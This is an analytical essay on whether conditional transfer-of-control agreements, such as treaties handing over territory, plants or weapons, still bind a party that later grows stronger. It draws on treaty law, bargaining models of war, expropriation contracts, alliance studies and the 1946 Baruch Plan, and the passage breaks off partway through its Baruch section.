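# Can conditional transfer-of-control agreements bind a future party that gains leverage?

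## What these agreements are and why later strength threatens them

A conditional transfer-of-control agreement transfers control of a territory, an army, a weapon or a technology from one party to another, either when a stated condition is met or immediately, with conditions that continue afterwards. Governments have used such agreements to hand over land, military command and nuclear warheads, and companies have written similar terms into commercial contracts. These agreements share a difficulty, which is that the parties sign when they need each other, but may no longer do so when the agreement has to be carried out.

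Suppose Country A has invented a process for making a scarce reactor fuel but has no ore. Country B has ore, and its own research programme is a few years behind. B agrees to ship ore for five years and to close its programme. In return, A agrees to put its plant under a joint board, with half the votes for each country, once a panel of engineers finds that the plant has run safely for twelve months. In the fifth year, the panel reports that the plant has passed. By then A has found ore on its own territory, and B's researchers have dispersed. If A now refuses to give up half the votes, B has nothing left to withhold that A needs.

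A had to make the promise to get the ore, and may have fully meant to keep it. Since then, A's leverage has grown, partly because of B's own shipments. Leverage here means what a party can gain by refusing to perform, given what the other side can do in response. The party whose leverage has grown since signing, in this case A, is called the rising party. If both sides foresee this shift, they may never sign at all, which political scientists call a commitment problem.

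### The parts of an agreement

Five parts are enough to describe any agreement of this kind.

| Part | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | The party that has control at signing | Country A |
| Recipient | The party to which control is to pass | The joint board, and through it Country B |
| Trigger | The event or finding that makes the transfer due | Twelve months of safe running |
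| Certifier | The person or body that decides whether the trigger has occurred | The panel of engineers |
| Consequence of breach | What a party loses if it does not perform | The ore shipments stop |

The last row is where A's growth weakens the agreement. A halt in shipments would have closed the plant in the first year, but in the fifth it would not hurt A. The certifier does not solve this problem, because its engineers can find that the plant has passed but cannot install the board, and they can inspect the plant only if A lets them in.

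In the example, the transfer has not happened yet, so the holder can defeat the agreement by doing nothing. Under other agreements, the holder transfers control first and the recipient accepts conditions on its later use. A might have given B the plant in the first year, on condition that B never sold fuel to third countries. If B then grew stronger, it could drop the condition, perhaps by selling to one customer at a time, while A would have to take some difficult or expensive step to get the plant back or make B stop. The party that gains strength can therefore be the holder or the recipient, and an agreement that protects well against one may give no protection against the other.

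### What counts as failure

People who say that such an agreement "failed" may mean any of four outcomes. In an open breach, A announces that it will keep the plant. In a delay, A affirms the promise but keeps asking for another year of tests. In a reinterpretation, A claims that "safely" means without a single unplanned shutdown, or that the board only advises. In a renegotiation by consent, B signs a new agreement that gives it a quarter of the votes and a discount on fuel, because it has no better option.

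Open breach is the easiest of these to recognise, so a rising party will usually prefer one of the others. Delay is hard to tell from caution, since a plant may really need another year of tests. A reinterpretation can be sincere, and it stands unless someone has the authority to decide which reading is right. Renegotiation is the hardest to classify, because A keeps its word and B gets more than it would from a refusal, yet B still loses part of what it was promised in return for five years of ore. A fair test is whether B would have signed the original agreement had it known the later terms. Because all three can weaken an agreement without openly breaking it, a low count of broken treaties is weak evidence that agreements of this kind hold.

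An agreement can bind A in three ways. It can place A under a legal duty, so that B has a legal claim if A refuses to perform. It can attach a penalty to refusal large enough to change A's choice, such as a deposit in a neutral bank that goes to B if A never seats the board. Or it can make refusal physically impossible, for example because the plant stands on B's soil or cannot run without a component that only B makes. As A grows, a deposit that was large for it at signing may become too small to deter it, and the physical obstacle weakens if A learns to make the component. The legal duty does not weaken as A grows stronger, but by itself it neither takes money from A nor physically stops A from refusing.

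### The duty in law

For states, the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, adopted in 1969, sets out the rules on that duty. It covers written agreements between states. It does not cover agreements with a company or between factions inside one country, though other law may make those binding. Under Article 26, every treaty in force binds its parties and they must perform it in good faith, a rule known as *pacta sunt servanda*. Article 27 adds that a state cannot use its domestic law to justify failing to perform a treaty. Neither article makes an exception based on the parties' relative strength, so A has the same obligations in the fifth year as in the first.

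Article 31 of the convention requires the parties to read a treaty in good faith, by the ordinary meaning of its words and in the light of its object and purpose, which makes it hard to defend a "joint" board on which B has no vote. But the article also gives weight to later practice that establishes the parties' agreement on what a term means. If B sits on an advisory board for several years without protest, A can cite that conduct to support its own reading. Similarly, under Article 45, a state that knows of a breach and accepts by its conduct that the treaty continues can lose the right to end the treaty over that breach.

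The parties may lawfully renegotiate, since Articles 39 and 54 let them amend a treaty or end it by consent. But under Article 52, a treaty is void if one side procured it by the threat or use of force in violation of the principles of the United Nations Charter. The article mentions no other kind of pressure, so it does not void new terms that B accepts only because it has nothing left to withhold.

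Article 60 defines a material breach as either a repudiation that the convention does not allow or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. A material breach of a treaty between two states entitles the injured state to invoke it as a ground for terminating or suspending the treaty. The breach does not end the treaty by itself, and if the other state contests the claim, the two must seek a peaceful settlement. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body of jurists that prepared the convention, explained in the commentary to its *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966) that this was because states had often alleged violations as a pretext for leaving treaties.

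This is a poor remedy for B. If A keeps the plant, B may terminate the treaty, but that releases A from the promise B wants performed. Suspending the treaty would have put pressure on A while it still needed ore. B may also claim reparation, which the Commission treated as a separate right, but it must then collect from a stronger state. If control has already passed, ending the treaty does not by itself return the plant. Some governments asked the Commission to provide for treaties under which one party had already taken its benefits before circumstances changed or performance became impossible. The Commission accepted that problems of fair adjustment could arise but doubted that a general rule could settle them.

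Article 60 has a stronger rule for treaties among several states. If one party's breach radically changes the position of all the others, each may suspend the treaty for itself without the others' agreement. The Commission had disarmament treaties in mind, where a state that waited for that agreement might be defenceless against the one that was arming.

A dispute between Chile and Peru, which the Commission also cites, shows that one party's obstruction must be serious before it releases the other from an agreement. The Treaty of Ancón provided for a plebiscite in a territory that both countries claimed. Peru argued that it was no longer bound by the clause because Chile had prevented the vote. The arbitrator, President Coolidge of the United States, rejected the argument. He held that abuses of administration could end such an agreement only if they were serious enough to frustrate its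 purpose. Peru had not shown that, so it remained bound.

### Why a shift in power is rarely an excuse

A rising party that wants to leave lawfully will look to Article 62, on fundamental change of circumstances. The older name of the doctrine is *rebus sic stantibus*, "things standing thus". The *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* break the rule into five conditions, and a state must satisfy all of them:

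- the change affects circumstances that existed when the parties concluded the treaty;
- the change is fundamental;
- the parties did not foresee it;
- those circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent;
- the change radically transforms the obligations still to be performed.

A's discovery of ore might count as a fundamental change in existing circumstances, but the remaining conditions are harder to meet. An agreement to receive ore now in exchange for votes later rests on the expectation that A's need for ore will eventually end, so A can hardly call that unforeseen. The obligation is also the same in kind, since A must still seat the same board with the same votes and merely finds doing so less attractive. Kulaga (2019), in *A Renaissance of the Doctrine of Rebus Sic Stantibus?*, points to a tension that narrows the rule further, because the circumstance must be so closely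 tied to the treaty's purpose that consent depended on it, yet not so plainly expressed in the treaty that the parties could foresee its change.

Article 62 has two exceptions. A state cannot rely on a change that results from its own breach, which would cover a holder that grew strong by cheating. It also cannot use the article against a treaty that establishes a boundary, and the Commission chose that wording to include treaties that cede territory.

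The leading case concerns a system of locks on the Danube that Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed in 1977 to build and run together. Hungary later abandoned its share of the works, and in May 1992 it declared the treaty at an end. It argued, among other things, that the socialist economic order had collapsed, the project had become less profitable and knowledge about the environment had advanced. The International Court of Justice rejected these arguments in 1997. It found that political conditions in 1977 had mattered to the treaty but were not linked closely enough to its object to be an essential basis of consent. It also found that lower profits had not transformed the obligations and that the environmental developments were not wholly unforeseen. The Court added that a plea of changed circumstances should succeed only in exceptional cases. A gain in strength by one party is therefore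 unlikely to qualify, since even the end of a political and economic system did not.

A recipient would also find it hard to shed the conditions while keeping what it received. In *Bremen v. Prussia*, which the Commission cites, the German Reichsgericht held the doctrine inapplicable to a party that sought release only from certain restrictive clauses, because those clauses had been an essential part of an exchange of territory. Article 44 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* similarly lets a state use Article 62 against single clauses only if they are separable from the rest of the treaty, were not an essential basis of the other side's consent, and performing the rest without them would not be unjust.

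States still plead changed circumstances. Kulaga quotes Hersch Lauterpacht, who wrote in 1933 that states had rarely broken treaties in the name of the doctrine, and that self-preservation was plainly not at stake when they did, unless one counted every change "in the constellation of power" that let a state ignore a burden with impunity. Charles de Gaulle came close to arguing from such a change in 1966, when he told President Johnson that the military arrangements made under the Atlantic alliance were no longer justified because the world had changed since 1949 and so had France's own situation and forces. France left NATO's integrated commands. In 2016 Russia suspended an agreement with the United States on the disposal of plutonium, citing hostile American conduct as a fundamental change of circumstances.

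A plea of changed circumstances that would lose in court may still be useful in a negotiation. Wehberg's *Pacta Sunt Servanda* (1959) reported that most writers thought changed circumstances give a party at most a right to demand revision in good faith, but no right to end or alter the agreement on its own. The Commission described the doctrine as a lever that could bring an obstinate party to compromise. The practical use of Article 62 for a state that has grown stronger is therefore to give its demand for new terms a respectable legal form.

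### A duty without an enforcer

Under Article 65 of the convention, a state that wants to leave a treaty must notify the other parties and wait at least three months, except in special urgency. If another party objects, they must seek a peaceful settlement. No general system obliges states to submit such disputes to a court, and a court that does rule cannot enforce its ruling itself. For this reason, the Danube judgment left much to the parties. The International Court of Justice found that Hungary had broken the treaty by abandoning its works, and that Czechoslovakia had broken it by diverting the river in October 1992 and taking between 80 and 90 per cent of its water. It held that the treaty was still in force despite these breaches. The parties then had to negotiate how to carry out the judgment, as they had agreed beforehand.

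India has rejected outright an arbitration ruling on the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, which divides six rivers between India and Pakistan. The treaty places lasting conditions on what India, the upstream state, may build on the three western rivers, though no event triggers a transfer of control. In April 2025, after a terrorist attack at Pahalgam, India put the treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan ended its support for cross-border terrorism. India has also demanded a renegotiation, citing changed demographic, environmental and technological conditions, according to Asianet Newsable's *Explained* (2026). On 31 August 2026, a Court of Arbitration in The Hague held unanimously that the suspension was unlawful. It rejected India's grounds, including sovereignty and material breach by Pakistan, according to The Free Press Journal's *India Rejects Hague Arbitration Award, Insists Indus Waters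 Treaty Remains Suspended* (2026).

India responded that the court's pronouncements would have no effect on its projects, as quoted in The Indian Express' *‘No jurisdiction’: India rejects international court’s order on Indus Water Treaty* (2026). India argues that the World Bank set up the court in breach of the treaty, and it has never appeared before the court. No higher body with power over both states can settle that objection. The court also ordered India not to pour concrete above certain levels at the Ratle dam until 90 days after a neutral expert gives his final decision, as The Tribune's *Indus Waters Treaty will remain in abeyance, says India* reports. Pakistan can now put the court's finding before other governments and lenders, but any penalty for ignoring it will have to come from them or from Pakistan itself.

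## When a stronger party still gains by keeping its word

Where no court can enforce an agreement, it lasts only while each party gains more by keeping it than by breaking it. Game theorists call an agreement self-enforcing if it meets this test at every stage. In the reactor-fuel example, whether Country A still seats the joint board once it has its own ore depends on what it would gain and lose by refusing.

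### The condition for keeping an agreement

The calculation uses four quantities. G is A's gain from refusing, expressed as a single sum today. C is the collateral, something of value that A loses at once if it refuses, such as a deposit in a neutral bank. L is A's loss in each later period because B stops cooperating. δ is the weight A gives to the next period compared with the present one. If δ is 0.9, a benefit of 1 is worth 0.9 to A today if it comes next year, and 0.81 if it comes the year after.

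Suppose that B answers a refusal by ending all cooperation for good, starting in the next period. A then loses δL, plus δ²L, plus δ³L and so on, which adds up to δL/(1−δ). A keeps the agreement if its gain from refusing is no larger than everything it would lose:

G ≤ C + δL/(1−δ)

With δ at 0.9, L at 2 and C at 5, the lost cooperation is worth 18 and the limit is 23, so A will seat the board if refusing would gain it 15, but not if it would gain 40. If A finds its own ore, it needs B less and L falls to 0.5. The lost cooperation is then worth only 4.5 and the limit drops to 9.5, so A refuses even when the gain is 15, although the promise, the plant and the deposit have not changed.

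A higher δ raises the value of future cooperation, so a patient party is more reliable when the gain from a breach comes once, as when a government seizes a shipment. But control of a plant or a territory usually benefits its owner every year. If keeping all the votes is worth g to A in each period, starting now, then G equals g/(1−δ), and the condition becomes g ≤ (1−δ)C + δL. As A grows more patient, the collateral term shrinks towards zero and A compares g with L alone. A deposit that A can lose only once is therefore a weak guarantee against a breach that benefits A in every period, so B needs to offer something that A will keep wanting.

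The formula also assumes that A would have valued B's cooperation forever. If L is 2 but A expects to need B for only five more periods, the lost cooperation is worth about 7.4 and the limit is 12.4, so a gain of 15 would make A refuse. A known end date can even prevent an agreement from starting. In *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*, Thomas and Worrall (1990) consider a company that invests in a country whose government can seize the investment without legal penalty. In a final period the government would certainly seize it. Knowing this, the company would not invest.

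B must also be willing to carry out its threat. Ending trade hurts B too, and after a refusal both countries may do better by resuming trade on new terms. If A expects B to give in, A will count L at less than its full value.

A penalty can also stop working once the injured party has used it. In 1962, Sri Lanka nationalised the petrol distribution facilities of three American oil companies. The United States cut off aid the following year under the Hickenlooper Amendment, which required the president to suspend aid to governments that took American property and did not settle promptly. As Thomas and Worrall recount, Sri Lanka then nationalised nearly all the remaining petroleum marketing facilities, because it had nothing more to lose. Penalties that the injured party can impose in stages avoid this problem, since some of the collateral is still at risk after the first breach.

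### Why the declining side may refuse or fight first

B can foresee all this at signing. If it expects to be too weak later to hold A to the agreement, it may prefer to use its strength now. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, developed this argument to explain why states fight even though war is costly and some peaceful settlement would leave both better off.

In his model, two states divide a prize in each of infinitely many periods. The rising state, A, chooses the division, and the declining state, B, either accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war takes the whole prize from then on. Both states know each other's strength and motives, so neither can bluff.

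Let the prize be worth 1 per period and the discount factor δ be 0.9, so the whole stream is worth 10. B would win a war now with probability 0.70, and fighting would cost it 0.5 once, so war is worth 7 − 0.5 = 6.5 to B. Suppose B's chance of winning will fall to 0.67 in the next period and stay there. From then on, A will leave B just enough to keep it from fighting, which is worth 6.7 − 0.5 = 6.2. The most A can add is all of today's prize. That gives B 1 + 0.9 × 6.2 = 6.58, slightly more than the 6.5 from war, so B can accept.

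If B's chance will fall to 0.66 instead, the later periods are worth only 6.1 to it. Even if B gets the whole of today's prize, its total is 1 + 0.9 × 6.1 = 6.49, so it does better by fighting now.

A fall of four percentage points can cause a war because it is permanent, while A has only one period in which to make up for it. B would receive 0.65 of today's prize even if power were not shifting, so A can add only 0.35. B loses 0.36 in today's terms from the fall to 0.66, which is more than A can add. Fearon's general condition for war is δp₂ − p₁ > c(1−δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning before and after the shift and c is B's cost of war. These numbers meet the condition, since the left side is 0.006 and the right side is 0.005.

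Both countries could still do better than war. If A gave B 0.66 of the prize in every period, B would get 6.6 in total and A would get 3.4, whereas a war would give A 3 less its own costs. But from the second period, A can cut B's share to 0.61 without provoking a war. B has no reason to believe that A will keep giving it 0.66, so it rejects an arrangement that both would prefer to war.

Fearon draws two conclusions that matter for transfers of control. First, B attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, and it need not expect A to attack. Second, the situation alone can create distrust, even when neither side is greedy or mistaken about the other. Reassuring B about A's intentions therefore does not solve the problem, since B already understands them.

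Fearon's main historical example is the summer of 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans to avoid a preventive attack, but Fearon judges such a deal "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing". A stronger Russia would have pressed harder there, and Austria would have had to give way. He does not claim that this alone caused the war. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia, so their fear of decline better explains why they were willing to risk war than why they would have decided to fight.

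The worked example depends on an assumption about who sets the later terms. A does so in every period, and it uses that power to hold B to the value of fighting. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a more demanding test, in which the declining side receives everything that the rising side could credibly leave it. Let V be the value of the whole stream, and let M be what a country can secure by fighting. War then follows when

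δM(A, next period) − M(A, now) > V − [M(A, now) + M(B, now)]

The left side measures the shift in power. The right side is the bargaining surplus, what remains of the stream after each country receives what it could win by force. If the shift is larger than the surplus, no credible offer by A can satisfy B.

Applying this test to the same example, with a war costing A 0.5 as well, gives a very different threshold:

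| B's later chance of winning | Who gets the later surplus | Most that B can get without war | B's choice, if war now is worth 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | A | 6.58 | Accept |
| 0.66 | A | 6.49 | Fight |
| 0.57 | B | 6.58 | Accept |
| 0.56 | B | 6.49 | Fight |

When B's chance is between 0.57 and 0.66, peace depends on how the countries divide the later surplus, so an agreement that gave B a secure veto over new terms could prevent a war. It could not once B's chance fell to 0.56, because A would fight rather than leave B enough. The veto would also have to survive A's growth, which is the original difficulty. But a veto that B can exercise without A's help is easier to keep than a promise of future generosity.

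The way a model treats losses from war also matters. In Fearon's model, war causes a one-time loss, which becomes trivial for states that care greatly about the future. In Powell's model, war permanently destroys a fixed share of what the states are fighting over. If it destroys a tenth, very patient states are sure to fight when the shift in the odds exceeds about 11 percentage points, and if it destroys a fifth, the threshold is 25 points. The small thresholds in the example are therefore a poor guide to how often declining states really fight, though the direction of the effect is the same in both models.

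Powell finds the same mechanism in models of coups, civil wars and laws that a government designs so its successors cannot change them. It requires only that the parties cannot commit to how they will divide things later, that each can use force or some other wasteful means to secure a share now, and that their power to do so is changing.

B usually loses less by refusing the agreement than by going to war. It can withhold its signature, keep its research programme open or ship the ore one month at a time. Each option preserves some of B's leverage but shrinks the joint gain. A may be able to rescue the agreement by limiting its own growth. Fearon notes that in the classical European balance of power, a state that gained territory was expected to let others make compensating gains, and sometimes did. Such a transfer works where a promise fails because it changes what A will be able to demand.

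### When control is itself a source of strength

In the first model, A grows stronger for reasons outside the agreement, but a transfer of control may itself make one party stronger. A country that receives a mountain pass can use it to press for the valley beyond, and one that receives half the votes on a board can use them to get the other half.

Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, studied this problem with two states that divide territory. In each period, one state takes or offers some land, and the other either accepts the new division or fights. The land each state held in the previous period determines its odds of winning a war, so every concession makes the next one harder to refuse. Fearon found that the state losing ground still does not fight at once if these odds change smoothly with the amount of land, because the proposing state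 can always choose a change small enough that the other prefers to accept it.

The result is peace through a long series of concessions. If each state's chance of winning equals its share of the land, the advancing state takes a slice of c(1−δ)² in every period, where c is the other state's cost of war. With c at 0.5 and δ at 0.9, each slice is 0.5 per cent of the territory. Starting from an even split, the advancing state needs about a hundred periods to take everything, and the other state never gains by fighting over the next slice.

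Whether the concessions stop depends on how strongly territory affects a state's chance of winning. If extra territory has less effect, so that defence is relatively easy, the two states reach a stable division. In the example above, halving the effect makes the concessions stop when the advancing state holds 60 per cent of the territory. If extra territory has a more than proportional effect, the state that is larger at the start eliminates the smaller one, or nearly does.

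War becomes possible again when a single concession sharply changes the odds. A river crossing or a ridge may do this, because a state either holds it or does not. Fearon's earlier article gives the example of Finland, which refused in 1939 to cede tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns believed that he would use them to press for more, and their refusal led to the Winter War. Fearon says only that Stalin's inability to commit himself may have caused or contributed to the war, and private information also complicated the bargaining.

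Powell showed that the same comparison of shift and surplus explains this case. He also found that Fearon's result depends on how the costs of war are modeled. If war costs a fixed sum, a jump in power of any size can lead patient states to fight, but if war destroys a share of the prize, the jump must be large, more than an ordinary hill would provide.

These results favour transferring control in small steps where the parties can. B might accept one board vote a year more readily than A would give up half the votes in a day. Small steps protect the parties against a violent breakdown, but they don't help the side that slowly loses. Economists call an outcome efficient when it avoids the waste of war, even if one state has disappeared by the end. Small steps are also impossible where control has to pass as a whole, for instance because a single code or commander governs its use.

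### Delaying the gains of the tempted party

Thomas and Worrall's 1994 investment model deals with the same problem from the side of the party that has to trust. Once a company has built a factory abroad, the host government needs the company less and can seize the output or raise taxes. The economist Raymond Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain. The host is the party that gains leverage, and the company can respond only by refusing to invest again.

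A simple contract would give the host the same share of profits each year. If that share does not keep the host from seizing the output, the company can invest less, so that there is less to seize. Thomas and Worrall found a better contract. The company starts with a small investment and pays the host little in the early years, then raises both over time. The total value of the payments to the host can stay the same, but as the larger payments come closer, the host has more to lose by breaking the contract, so the company can safely invest more.

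Delaying payments can make the keeping condition much easier for A to meet, at no extra cost to B. Suppose that B pays A 2 in every period, starting today, with δ at 0.9. After each payment, the remaining payments are worth 18 to A. B could instead pay nothing for five periods and about 3.39 in each period after that. Both plans are worth 20 at the start, but under the second, A has 20 to lose in the first period and about 30.5 by the fifth.

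But delayed payment works only if A cares mainly about the total value of the payments and little about their timing, so a poor or risk-averse government may refuse it. A must also trust B to pay later, when B will be tempted to keep the money. Thomas and Worrall therefore consider only contracts that both sides gain by keeping at every date. In their model, the company earns less and less over time, and in some cases the host eventually takes all the expected profit. The contract prevents expropriation partly by gradually giving the host what it could have seized.

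Some real contracts have followed this pattern. "Fade-in" agreements, which gradually transfer ownership to the host country, became popular in the early 1970s. The Andean Pact countries required new foreign firms to sell 51 per cent of their ownership over 15 to 20 years. Companies also held back investment to have something new to offer. Imperial Oil cancelled a tar sands project at Cold Lake in Canada in 1981, after oil prices fell and the government introduced a new energy programme. The project later resumed in six stages, and one executive explained that the company wanted to make sure the incentives were still there.

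The record of expropriation suggests that host governments often kept such bargains, though it is hard to interpret. Thomas and Worrall cite Stephen Kobrin's count, in which governments in 76 developing countries forced at least 1,535 firms to give up ownership between 1960 and 1976, or 4.4 per cent of the stock of foreign-owned firms in those countries. The count includes forced renegotiations only if ownership changed hands. It would leave out a government that let the company stay but took more of its income, as the United Kingdom did when it raised its basic tax rate on North Sea oil in several steps from 45 per cent in 1978 to 75 per cent in 1982. Major expropriations stopped after 1978, but this does not prove that better contracts were responsible. Thomas and Worrall give several possible reasons, including an excess supply of primary products that made seizure less attractive.

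### Can institutions raise the cost of leaving?

A leading state may be able to increase what it would lose by breaking an agreement. G. John Ikenberry made the best-known case for this in *After Victory* (2001), a study of the settlements after the wars that ended in 1815, 1918 and 1945. A state that has just won a major war has more power than it can expect to keep, so it has reason to accept limits now in exchange for rules that will still favour it when others have recovered. Weaker states accept its lead because joint institutions give them a voice and make the leader less likely to dominate or abandon them.

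In Ikenberry's account, these institutions become harder to leave over time because officials, armies and firms build their plans around them. Withdrawing in the twentieth year disrupts much more than it would have in the first, so L in the keeping condition rises while the institution lasts. Ikenberry thought democracies could bind themselves better than other states because outsiders can watch their decisions and try to influence them.

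Randall Schweller, a realist political scientist, rejected much of this in a review essay the same year. Realists hold that power and interest govern what states do, and Schweller doubted that institutions could restrain a dominant state when restraint went against its interests. He attributed American cooperation after 1945 largely to the Soviet threat, which made allies valuable. Ikenberry's book contains a partial answer, which is that the Western institutions survived the end of the Cold War and took in new members. But their survival is weak evidence of restraint unless the United States had a strong reason to leave. Neither side can settle the dispute using years when membership served American interests anyway.

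Ikenberry's argument is also harder to apply to a party that is still rising. The victors he describes bind themselves because they expect to decline and want insurance. A country that expects its lead to grow has less use for insurance, and it may need its partners less each year even as they need it more. The argument works best for an agreement signed at the peak of a party's strength, or when the party is unsure how long its strength will last.

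Scholars also dispute how much can be learned from the fact that states usually keep treaties. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that most states comply with most of their obligations most of the time. They attributed many violations to unclear wording, lack of administrative capacity or the time that social and economic change takes. On this view, the usual remedy is to clarify the rules, share information and help states comply. Sanctions are expensive to impose, and governments seldom use them consistently.

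George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states keep many treaties because they commit to little beyond what they would have done anyway. They measured a treaty's depth by how far it moves a state from what it would do without one. A deeper treaty offers greater joint gains but usually creates a greater temptation to cheat, so it needs stronger enforcement. Under the keeping condition, if refusing would gain A only 3, A performs without collateral even after L has fallen to 0.5, because the limit is then 4.5.

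Defenders of the Chayes view can answer that negotiation also changes what governments want, and that a treaty may look undemanding only because the parties worked out terms that each could meet. This is a fair objection to treating every kept treaty as empty, but it does not help much with transfers of control, which are deep by design. A party that hands over an army or a plant is doing something it would almost never do alone, so a high rate of compliance across all treaties is weak evidence of whether it will go through with the transfer.

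### Evidence from cease-fires and alliances

No large data set covers conditional transfers of control, but researchers have studied related promises in settlements that end wars between states and in alliances that oblige states to join an ally's war.

Suzanne Werner's *The Precarious Nature of Peace* (1999) examined how long peace lasted after interstate wars between 1816 and 1992. She used duration analysis, which estimates the risk that peace will fail at each point, given that it has lasted until then. She compared three explanations for renewed war: unresolved issues from the original war, poor enforcement of the terms, and a new reason for one side to renegotiate. Her results gave most support to the last. Former enemies were more likely to fight again when their relative power changed after the settlement. One would expect this pattern if a state that grew stronger demanded terms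 to match its new position.

Virginia Page Fortna reached a more hopeful conclusion about the design of agreements in *Scraps of Paper?* (2003). She applied the same kind of method to 48 cease-fires in interstate wars from 1946 onwards and found that peace lasted longer where agreements were stronger, with measures such as demilitarised zones, peacekeepers, outside guarantees and joint commissions to settle disputes. The association remained after she controlled for other influences on the prospects for peace, including how decisively the war had ended and the balance of capabilities. She did this to try to rule out the possibility that states write strong agreements when they already expect peace.

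Werner and Yuen (2005), in *Making and Keeping Peace*, accepted that such terms can help but doubted that they explain why some settlements last. They argued that a settlement is stable when it reflects what both sides expect from further fighting, and that an outside power that forces a cease-fire can stop a war before the two sides agree on what to expect. They found that cease-fires reached under such pressure were significantly more likely to fail, and that strong terms did little to prevent this.

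These findings are compatible. Monitoring and a buffer zone can slow a breach and reduce the gain from it, which helps when both sides are nearly indifferent between keeping the agreement and breaking it. They are unlikely to preserve a settlement that has drifted far from the balance of power. But with only 48 cease-fires, it is hard to separate the effects of terms, pressure and power, particularly when the same diplomats may be responsible for both the pressure and the terms.

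The studies also count a settlement as successful if war does not resume. If a weaker state quietly gives up part of what it was promised because it cannot risk another war, they still count the case as durable peace. For an agreement on control, that could be a serious failure. The studies therefore test whether agreements prevent violence more than whether the rising party keeps its promises.

Alliances are a closer case because they contain a promise that a state must carry out when a trigger occurs. Early studies found that allies joined each other in war only about 25 per cent of the time. *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (2000) challenged that figure by examining the treaty texts, many of which limit the promise to a particular enemy or kind of attack, so a state that stays out of a war its treaty does not cover has not broken its promise. Brett Ashley Leeds's *Alliance Reliability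 in Times of War* (2003), which covers alliances tested by war between 1816 and 1944, found that states fulfilled their commitments about 75 per cent of the time.

Leeds found that states were more likely to violate an alliance when their power, or the political process by which they made policy, had changed since they signed it. Violations were also more likely among major powers and non-democracies, which she expected to lose less by breaking their word. Of these studies, Leeds's supports the keeping condition most directly, because a change in power alters what a state gains or loses by keeping the agreement, and a major power has less to fear from the other side's response.

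An alliance is still an easier promise to keep than a transfer of control in some respects. A state that joins a war keeps command of its own army and often has its own reasons to stop the attacker. But it may lose thousands of soldiers within weeks. The 75 per cent figure therefore cannot be used as an estimate for agreements like the one A and B signed, though it does refute the view that states ignore their promises whenever keeping them is burdensome.

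### The agreements that nobody signs

All these records share a selection problem. Governments try to avoid agreements they expect the other side to break, so the agreements that exist are not a representative sample of those that might have been made.

Suppose officials consider 100 possible transfers, of which 70 would hold after a shift in power and 30 would fail. The weaker parties recognise 25 of the 30 bad ones and decline to sign. Of the 75 agreements that remain, 70 hold, a success rate of 93 per cent. This high rate would come mostly from the weaker parties' caution, but an observer who saw only those 75 agreements might conclude that promises bind strong states very well. The rate also would not show how to make the other 25 agreements possible.

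Selection effects can also make commitments look weaker than they are. An attacker is more likely to choose a victim whose ally it expects to stay out of the war. Alliances that everyone expects to hold may never face a war, so a study of alliances in wartime misses many of the most reliable ones. Similarly, negotiators may add inspectors and guarantees mainly where they expect trouble. If those agreements fail more often than others, the added terms may look useless even if they delayed the failure.

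Two governments may fail to agree for years because they expect an agreement to last, not because they fear betrayal. Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) treats cooperation as two linked problems, in which states first bargain over terms and then have to enforce them. Enforcement is easier when both sides care strongly about the future, but the terms will then bind for a long time, so each side has more reason to hold out for better ones.

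The most informative cases are therefore those in which the shift in power came as a surprise, or in which the weaker side foresaw it but had no better choice than to sign. A surprise shift could not have deterred the parties from signing, and a side with no better choice may sign without expecting the promise to hold.

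## The Baruch Plan's promise to give up the atomic monopoly

The Baruch Plan of 1946 was never signed. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to stop making them, dispose of those it had and hand its plants to an international authority once a system of control was working. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and give up its own bomb programme before it knew whether the United States would keep its promise. The talks failed, so the promise was never tested, but they left a detailed record of why a weaker party might refuse to rely on one like it.

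### How the plan took shape

In January 1946, Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, his Under Secretary, to work out an American policy on controlling atomic energy. The committee relied on a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer shaped much of the board's thinking. Their work, usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, appeared in March as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), by Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues.

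The consultants believed that inspection alone could not stop a government from using a civilian plant to supply a bomb, because civilian and weapons production share most of their steps. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, that would own the world's uranium and thorium and run every activity that could lead to a weapon. States could still do research and run power plants with material then thought unfit for bombs. The Authority would also spread its plants across several countries, which the consultants hoped would leave a balance of facilities between states if the system ever broke down (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021).

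President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants, and he changed their plan. He left more of the industry in private hands and added penalties for any state that illegally kept a bomb or seized one of the Authority's plants. Under his version, no permanent member of the Security Council could veto those penalties.

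In his speech of 14 June 1946, Baruch said that nations first had to agree on "an adequate system for control", put it into "effective operation" and set up punishments (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). The United States would then stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and give the Authority full information on how to make them. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, dates the halt in production from the founding of the Authority, which could have been years earlier than Baruch's wording supports.

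### What each side would give up first

Before the Baruch Plan, at a conference in Moscow in December 1945, the Soviet government agreed that the commission would work by separate stages. According to Wu, the Soviets agreed mainly in exchange for a close tie between the commission and the Security Council, where they had a veto. Baruch kept the stages but proposed to remove the veto over punishments, so Moscow stood to lose part of what it had bargained for.

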